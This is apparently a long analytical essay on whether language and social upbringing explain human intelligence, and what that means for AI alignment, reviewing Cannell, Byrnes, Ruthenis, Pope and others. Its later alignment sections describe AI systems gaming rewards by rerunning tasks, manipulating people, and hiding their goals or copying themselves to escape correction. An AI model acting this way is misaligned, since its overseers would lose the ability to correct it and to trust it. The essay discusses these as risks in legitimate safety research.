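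A model trained on text has to guess what was happening from the words alone, and often can't tell why someone wrote them. For example, a colleague who mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning probably does so because it is usually unlocked. Beuls and Van Eecke think the lack of real situations and intentions explains why LLMs need so much text, sometimes invent facts and struggle to reason as people do. The criticism of their reasoning no longer holds in general, because LLMs have improved since 2024 and now solve research problems. Beuls and Van Eecke said their argument would not apply in the same way to models that learned from experiences and goals like a person's, and they considered images and rewards a small step in that direction.

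They also describe two experiments by their research groups. In the first, ten agents looked at scenes with three to ten objects. A speaker had to draw a listener's attention to one object with a single word, and invented one if it had no suitable word. The listener pointed to its guess, and the speaker showed it the right answer. Both then favoured words that had worked. After 50,000 exchanges, or about 10,000 for each agent, the agents succeeded about 90% of the time. After a million, they succeeded more than 99% of the time, even with new scenes, and each used about 50 words. One agent used the word "demoxu" mostly for small round objects.

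In the second experiment, a tutor asked a learner English questions about a scene, such as "How many blocks are there?" If the learner couldn't answer, the tutor supplied the answer. The learner then looked for a series of steps that would have led to that answer, such as finding all the blocks and counting them. When the tutor later asked "How many spheres are there?", the learner could compare the two questions and learn a general pattern with a slot for the kind of object. It could answer essentially all the questions after about 25,000 exchanges.

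Unlike LLMs, these agents learned language by using it. But the researchers had built in much of what a child has to develop, such as knowing how to take turns, point and treat one object as the topic. In the second experiment, the learner could also already count and recognise shapes and colours, so language gave it a way to answer questions but no new ability to count. Beuls and Van Eecke do not expect such simulations to match LLMs soon. The experiments show that interaction can give words meanings tied to things outside text, but they don't show that interaction would make a general learner more intelligent.

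In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider the broader problem that current AI systems don't control their own learning. A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child use it, listen to instructions or imagine what it could do, and can switch between these at any moment. An AI model's engineers choose its data, design its rewards and decide the order of its training. Once the model is in use, it learns "essentially *nothing*". Dupoux and colleagues say that AI researchers have studied learning by observation and learning by action too separately, have left decisions about learning to engineers, and have no effective way to build a system that combines all of these at scale.

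The paper proposes a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, and System B learns by acting. System M controls when each one is used and what the learner pays attention to, based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty. Copying needs all three, because the learner has to notice a useful demonstration, understand it and work out how to do the same thing with a different body. The design is still a sketch, as the paper acknowledges.

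Dupoux and colleagues are right that current systems learn far less on their own than a child does, but "essentially nothing" is too strong if it includes what a system learns during a task. The agents that followed an expert learned each new order without any change to their networks' weights, although they forget it when the episode ends. LLMs can also use notes from earlier attempts.

Cannell also wanted an agent to learn actively, but he would probably leave more to experience than Dupoux and colleagues would. Their System M would have fixed rules in place of what evolution provides, and could have a built-in response to signals such as another person's direct gaze. They suggest that System M could still support learning through conversation. If they are right, placing a general learner among speaking adults might fail unless it is built to pay attention to them from the start.

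### Language without a social life

LLMs became fluent without having a caregiver, pointing at anything or needing to ask for food, so learning a language can't require social interaction in every kind of learner. It could still be necessary for a learner with only a child's experience, but the BabyLM results cast some doubt on that too, at least for grammar. Social interaction probably contributes more to knowing what people mean and why they are talking, and to wanting to talk.

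LLMs did depend on people's social lives, however. People wrote almost every sentence in their training data for others to read. Billions of people had already agreed on what words mean, explained things to one another and recorded the results. An LLM could learn without taking part in those conversations because it had access to so much of what they produced. A child born into a community with no language, like the first pupils at the school in Managua, has no such record to learn from.

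Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) build on this point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that many others have gathered, and argue that we should not think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for instance, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know without being intelligent itself. On this view, an LLM is a new way for people to learn from other people. Cannell similarly called LLMs tools that a brain could use.

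This interpretation fits the transmission version of the enabling claim very well. If the main benefit of language is that it lets people share and store what they learn, a system that learned from most of the written record should be extremely capable even without a childhood. Its capability would come from the culture, and the success of LLMs would show how much of that culture can be written down.

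But current systems do things that no earlier cultural technology has done. In October 2026, OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, whereas a library doesn't produce proofs that none of its authors knew. Novelty alone doesn't show that a system is an agent, because markets can also produce results that no participant intended. Still, a system that pursues a problem, tests its ideas and corrects its mistakes is hard to describe without treating it as some sort of agent. It can be both an agent and a cultural technology, as a human teacher arguably is.

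### Societies of language models

Some researchers now put many LLM-based agents in a shared world, which looks a lot like Cannell's first route. Robert Yang, a neuroscientist who left MIT to found Altera, ran Minecraft simulations with up to about 1,000 agents. Altera reported in *Project Sid* (2024) that agents in a village took up different jobs, such as farming and guarding, without being assigned to them. Agents also voted to change tax rules after other agents campaigned on the issue, and some spread a parody religion from town to town.

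These agents could already use language when the simulations began. Their LLMs had also been trained on text about villages, taxes and religions, so the agents may have been reproducing patterns from that text. The simulations can show how fluent agents behave in groups, but not how a group develops a language or how language changes a mind that lacked it. The ten agents that invented words for objects are better evidence about how a group develops a language, even though they could say very little.

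LLM societies could still help test the claim that language makes culture accumulate. Researchers could place the agents in a world with unfamiliar physical laws, so that the training data would not contain the answers. They could replace each agent after a limited time, erase its notes, and vary whether newcomers could ask questions or only watch. If the groups that talked discovered much more over many generations, the difference would have to come from communication. However, this would test the effect of talking to others, not of having language, because the silent agents would still reason in words.

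## What the answer changes for AI alignment

AI alignment, roughly as Byrnes defines it, is the problem of building an AI whose motives are the ones its designers intended. This definition leaves open what those motives should be. If language and culture explain how humans pulled so far ahead of other animals, that affects whether AI might pull ahead just as suddenly, before developers can correct their mistakes. If an AI can pick up human values by learning our language and living among us, developers may need to design less of its motivation themselves.

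### Will AI's abilities jump as ours did?

Cannell thinks culture caused the jump from animal to human intelligence, and that AI won't make a similar jump because it already learns from that culture. Ruthenis expects a jump when a machine first forms a general method of reasoning. Forum writers call such a jump a "sharp left turn" if an AI's abilities grow rapidly and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

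Quintin Pope, another writer on AI alignment, makes an argument similar to Cannell's in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, what a brain learned was lost at death. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution (1.2 billion divided by 10,000).

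On this view, humans advanced rapidly because they stopped losing an enormous amount of learning. AI developers don't waste computation on that scale. They put most of it into one long training run, instead of training millions of short-lived models and keeping only small changes to the design. In one experiment, an inner learner used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer process that shaped it, but later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner learning. Pope concludes that AI development has no billionfold waste left to eliminate.

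This argument works only if the human jump came from keeping more of what individuals learned, AI has already made the same gain, and no other change of similar size is still to come.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's evolutionary history misleading. Chimpanzees also pass on skills, so death doesn't erase everything an animal learns, yet their abilities never grew rapidly as humans' did. Pope has replied that these channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation a fixed advantage beyond its genes, not a growing one. That fits the simple model of copying losses, in which a culture with 50% fidelity levels off at two units of knowledge.

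But then whatever raised the limit was the decisive change. One of Pope's critics compares language to a modem, which lets an old telephone line carry far more than voice calls did. If language was that kind of improvement, a better way for AIs to pass on what they learn might also have a large effect.

It's also doubtful that AI has already made the same gain. LLMs learn from human culture, but most of what a model works out during a task is lost unless it writes notes or its developers train on the transcript. In this respect, models resemble the animals in Pope's account, which pass on little of what they learn.

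A commenter on another version of his essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, lists this failure as one of the ways current AI is inefficient. If each token counts as a second of experience, 10 trillion tokens are about 317,000 years of it. A system that learned from that much experience as efficiently as a person does would improve extremely fast, but the commenter doesn't expect AI to gain that efficiency all at once.

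Human progress sped up again with farming and the scientific revolution, long after language appeared. Cannell could attribute both to larger populations and better records, since his N×T formula allows knowledge to keep growing. But a million copies of an AI that share their results would also increase N, the population term. AI could therefore get a large boost from a culture of its own even if the original human transition never repeats.

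Pope accepts that AI might still improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, for example from rapid biology experiments. He expects these changes to be less abrupt, and thinks developers could test their safety methods along the way. He compared eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, with eleven recent technical advances, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. That's mildly reassuring, but most of the advances made training more efficient or more stable. None let a model keep learning on its own, and a conflict seems more likely with an advance that does.

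### What Ruthenis has to assume

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of this standard can't carry out some computations, however fast it is. Ruthenis thinks there is a similar divide between minds that can form ideas to suit any new situation and minds that can only adapt the ideas they already have.

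Ruthenis gives the example of an LLM that is told "vulpnftj = -1" and asked for 3 + vulpnftj. It correctly answers 2, although it has probably never seen that variable before. He suggests that it has a ready-made template for arithmetic, with a slot for any variable name. He thinks LLMs do everything this way, using templates for whole subjects as well as single sums. If he is right, LLMs would look creative without being able to make new templates.

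Ruthenis compares the arrival of general reasoning to grokking, in which a network slowly builds the machinery for a task and its performance improves sharply once the parts work together. The effects needn't be immediate. Modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations, and an AI's general reasoning might at first have little computing power or be overridden by older habits. But LLMs are already so large that he fears the first one to reason generally would be far more capable than humans almost at once.

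His forecast therefore requires that general reasoning is a single mechanism, that current AI lacks it, and that it would quickly transform any system that acquired it.

A commenter pointed out that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Some extremely simple systems meet it, and there is no higher standard of the same kind. If intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the recurrent networks of 1995. So even if the analogy holds, it gives no reason to think the threshold lies ahead.

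The same commenter asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis replied that animals would vary more in their mental abilities. We might see octopuses carry out plans that clearly benefited them, yet be unable to understand how those plans worked. Our success in understanding so much is some evidence that human reasoning is very general, but that generality could have developed gradually.

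The claim that current AI lacks general reasoning has become harder to defend. In 2023, Ruthenis defended it by citing the absence of scientific breakthroughs and calling LLMs' ideas "stale". He also argued that useful creativity, general intelligence and the pursuit of goals are inseparable, so nobody could build an AI that was brilliant at mathematics and limited elsewhere. AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that surprised a specialist. If the proof took general reasoning, AI acquired it without the overwhelming jump he feared. Otherwise, highly original mathematics is possible without general reasoning, and one of his main reasons for expecting a sharp divide is wrong.

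He could answer that proving a conjecture is easier than inventing a new field of science, and that he had named inventing a field as a definitive test. He also thought that only a strongly superintelligent system could pass that test, and that a warning would be useless by then. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicted that no known route of progress would reach AGI. That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was surer than ever that LLMs wouldn't scale to AGI. He still put the chance that LLMs would transform the world, or end it, at about 20%. He wrote both pieces before the proofs of autumn 2026.

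The pace of progress can't settle the dispute. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described AI as getting "gradually but relentlessly" more useful each month, but a later update noted that many experts had suddenly begun predicting an imminent explosion in its abilities. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked too cautious by early March.

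Progress can be faster than forecast without a sudden jump, and steady scores don't rule out a later one, since in grokking a model's internal changes begin before its test scores improve. A better test than tracking scores is to search models for a single mechanism that serves many subjects. Han and colleagues' results are evidence against such a mechanism in the models they studied.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for building AGI, but he still expects a jump of another kind. He expects a future advance to let AI learn for itself in any field, including economics and philosophy, where a proof checker can't verify the answers. He thinks the change will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people will waste that time.

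*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a thought experiment about a designer called Ev, who sets up humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years. The long absence would be a problem for Ev whether language, brain size or something else had made people so capable. This version of the worry holds up better than Ruthenis's because it doesn't require a single mechanism of general reasoning. Developers can also act on it by controlling how much an AI learns between checks.

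### Would a human upbringing produce human values?

Cannell expects AGI to be familiar and human-like because it will learn from human languages and knowledge. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he argues that an AI living among people must learn to predict them, and that it can't do this well without learning what they want. On this view, an AI trained in a suitable environment would learn what people value without being taught it separately.

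But a con artist also knows what people want. Cannell recognises this, and says engineers would still have to connect the AI's models of other people to its own motives. In simplified form, the AI's goal would become

*U* = *w*₁*Û*₁ + *w*₂*Û*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*Û*ₙ

where *Û*₁ is the AI's estimate of how much the first person would like an outcome, and *w*₁ is how much that person counts. If every weight is zero, the AI can understand everyone perfectly and care about no one.

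The AI's estimates of other people's goals are somewhere among billions of connections, and they don't exist until it has done much of its learning, so engineers can't wire them up in advance. Cannell proposes copying evolution's method of matching crude inborn detectors to learned concepts. The matching has to happen at the right stage and in roughly the expected surroundings, or a detector can attach to the wrong thing, as can happen in imprinting. Unlike evolution, engineers could also raise one AI, find the circuits that represent other people's goals, and use a trimmed copy of them to guide the next AI.

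Something must also drive the AI while it is still learning about people. Cannell proposes curiosity and "empowerment", which means keeping many options open. The usual measure of empowerment is how much information an agent's actions carry about its later observations. If each action has only one possible result, this equals log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one locked in a single room has none.

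An AI that only wanted empowerment would be dangerous, as Cannell acknowledges. He plans for it to begin selfish and become altruistic as it matures, and he considers balancing the two the central difficulty.

Byrnes gives an example against the idea that a good home is enough to align an AI. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose we add software that makes it wander around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, and then play itself for ten years. It has the same surroundings as the family's child, but it learns only which chess positions are good. Byrnes expected his opponent in the debate to object that this isn't the kind of AI under discussion. He wrote that this was his point, since people who expect a human childhood to work are already assuming a great deal about the AI's nature.

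The example shows that being around people isn't enough to produce human values, but Cannell doesn't claim that it is. A curious AI would pay attention to the family and would probably learn a lot about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a harder case for Cannell, in which loving parents raise an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could learn exactly what its parents value and use that knowledge to get more paperclips.

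Copying what people say wouldn't close the gap either. Byrnes notes that children say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, not whenever other people typically say it. They learn the words, but not the hunger that prompts them.

### How much is innate?

Cannell and Byrnes agree that people have some innate drives but disagree about how many. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses that human social instincts consist of around 30 separate reactions, and suspects that Cannell would say about five. Cannell accepts that sexual attraction is partly innate and that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts. He also called it reasonable that a full description of human rewards might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code.

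They clearly disagree about status. Cannell points out that newborns can't control their limbs. He argues that they learn to because a general drive pushes them to control any hidden factor that affects what happens next. A parent's opinion of the child is another hidden factor, and it determines whether the child gets food, attention or permission. Cannell argues that the same drive applies to both limbs and opinions, so children learn to influence both and need no separate drive to seek status.

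Byrnes replies that infants can't work out which actions will keep their options open, so evolution gave them simpler drives that usually have that effect, such as a fear of heights. Adults also do useful things without knowing why they are useful. A person with a quick temper may gain a reputation that deters bullies, but that isn't why the person gets angry.

Observing adults won't easily settle this, because a learned motive can come to feel as basic as an innate one. Byrnes and Cannell had the same difficulty with why people like certain landscapes. Byrnes thinks the liking is simple and inborn, while Cannell thinks people like views that give them information. They also disagreed about how much information someone gets from a river they have seen through the same window for three years.

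Researchers could test this more cleanly in artificial agents by giving a group of them only curiosity and empowerment and seeing whether they start to seek one another's approval. The agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained needed an extra task just to pay attention to an expert, which slightly favours Byrnes's view.

However, a learned status drive wouldn't help much with alignment. An agent that wants to control what its parents believe can either help them or lie to them, whichever works better. If Cannell is right, the process that teaches children to seek approval could equally teach an AI to manipulate people. The AI's kindness would have to come from the connection he wants engineers to build.

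### Byrnes's current position

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI that learns and thinks on the same principles as a human brain, which nobody has built. It would have a reward function, code that determines which experiences count as good or bad for it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of a series he revised in January 2026, he proposes that good motives require both suitable innate social instincts and suitable life experience.

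*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises Byrnes's reasons for thinking the instincts are indispensable. If programmers set the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, to zero in every situation, it acts at random forever and never develops a concern for justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that organise aggression, and others that organise parenting and social behaviour. Byrnes expects the same in people. The MuZero example shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not how specific the reward has to be, which is what he and Cannell disagree about.

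The revision also gives childhood a smaller role. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left the environment it was raised in, much as children who move to a distant city drop habits their parents taught them. Byrnes starts by assuming that its long-run behaviour will depend on its rewards and the real world, and very little on how its makers raised it.

He qualifies this by noting that people from different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and that severe neglect does lasting harm. He adds that an AGI might do something irreversible, or rewrite its own code, before later experience could correct it.

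He thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, but he doubts this is practical. If an AGI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could have 20 years of experience in about a week. Including 2,000 hours of live conversation would stretch that to about three months, and less careful competitors would skip the conversation. He suggests the AGI might instead learn mostly by watching sped-up videos.

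A lifetime of watching other people didn't teach home signers in Nicaragua to count exactly or to predict false beliefs, so watching videos might not teach an AI to do so either. But the home signers couldn't follow what people were saying, and an AI presumably could.

Byrnes doesn't find the good behaviour of today's LLMs reassuring. He argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, which makes them likely to follow instructions sensibly but unable to figure things out far beyond what people already know. The recent proofs are evidence against that limit. Rewards also now play a large part in training, so current systems are no longer the nearly pure imitators he describes, which makes his warning about rewards more urgent. Fable 5's reruns to get a better score are the sort of behaviour he expects from a system that learns to maximise a reward.

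Developers currently deal with such problems by switching a system off, changing its rewards or training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to fail once an AI can plan well enough to anticipate it. Just as someone might pack a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed, an AI that expects its developers to change its goals might hide those goals or copy itself elsewhere.

### Testing goals separately from language

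If language is one module among several, a system's fluent and sensible talk about kindness is evidence about its language and its knowledge of people, but much weaker evidence about what it will do when kindness conflicts with its other goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's account of the brain, which distinguishes fairly sharply between a learning subsystem, which would include the language network, and a steering subsystem that trains it.

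Engineers could then work on the steering part directly. Byrnes thinks some human social instincts are separate enough that designers could weaken the instinct to enjoy others' misfortunes and strengthen compassion, though he expects side effects. His revised series adds reward function design to the research he recommends. He complains that researchers have studied how to maximise rewards far more than what to reward.

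To find out how much rewards and upbringing each shape an agent's goals, researchers could raise one group of simulated agents with different rewards but the same companions, and another with the same rewards but different companions. If upbringing matters most, agents with the same upbringing should end up with similar goals despite their different rewards. The tests would have to include situations where an agent would benefit from being selfish and nobody seems to be watching. Byrnes believes that 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 very different sets of goals, but that the agents might all behave alike for a while, because staying alive and gaining resources help with almost any goal.

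Goals are less conveniently separated from language in an LLM than in a person. A person's hypothalamus keeps working throughout life, whereas developers use an LLM's reward only during training. Any goals the LLM acquires from it are somewhere in the same network as its grammar and facts. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that handle language and several kinds of reasoning, but not for ones that set goals.

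Even if researchers found such neurons, Byrnes doubts that inspecting them would be enough for an AI that keeps learning. Researchers might have to check millions of learned concepts, some as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's instincts, and these concepts would change as the AI ran. Cannell's plan to find and reuse the circuits that represent other people's goals would face the same problem.

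An AI's goals may not have to be very human, however. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour whenever it gets a real opportunity to go rogue. This is less demanding than reproducing human values, and developers could pursue it without first settling how many human drives are innate. They would still need to know how the AI behaves when it has such an opportunity, which they can't learn by talking to it about its values.
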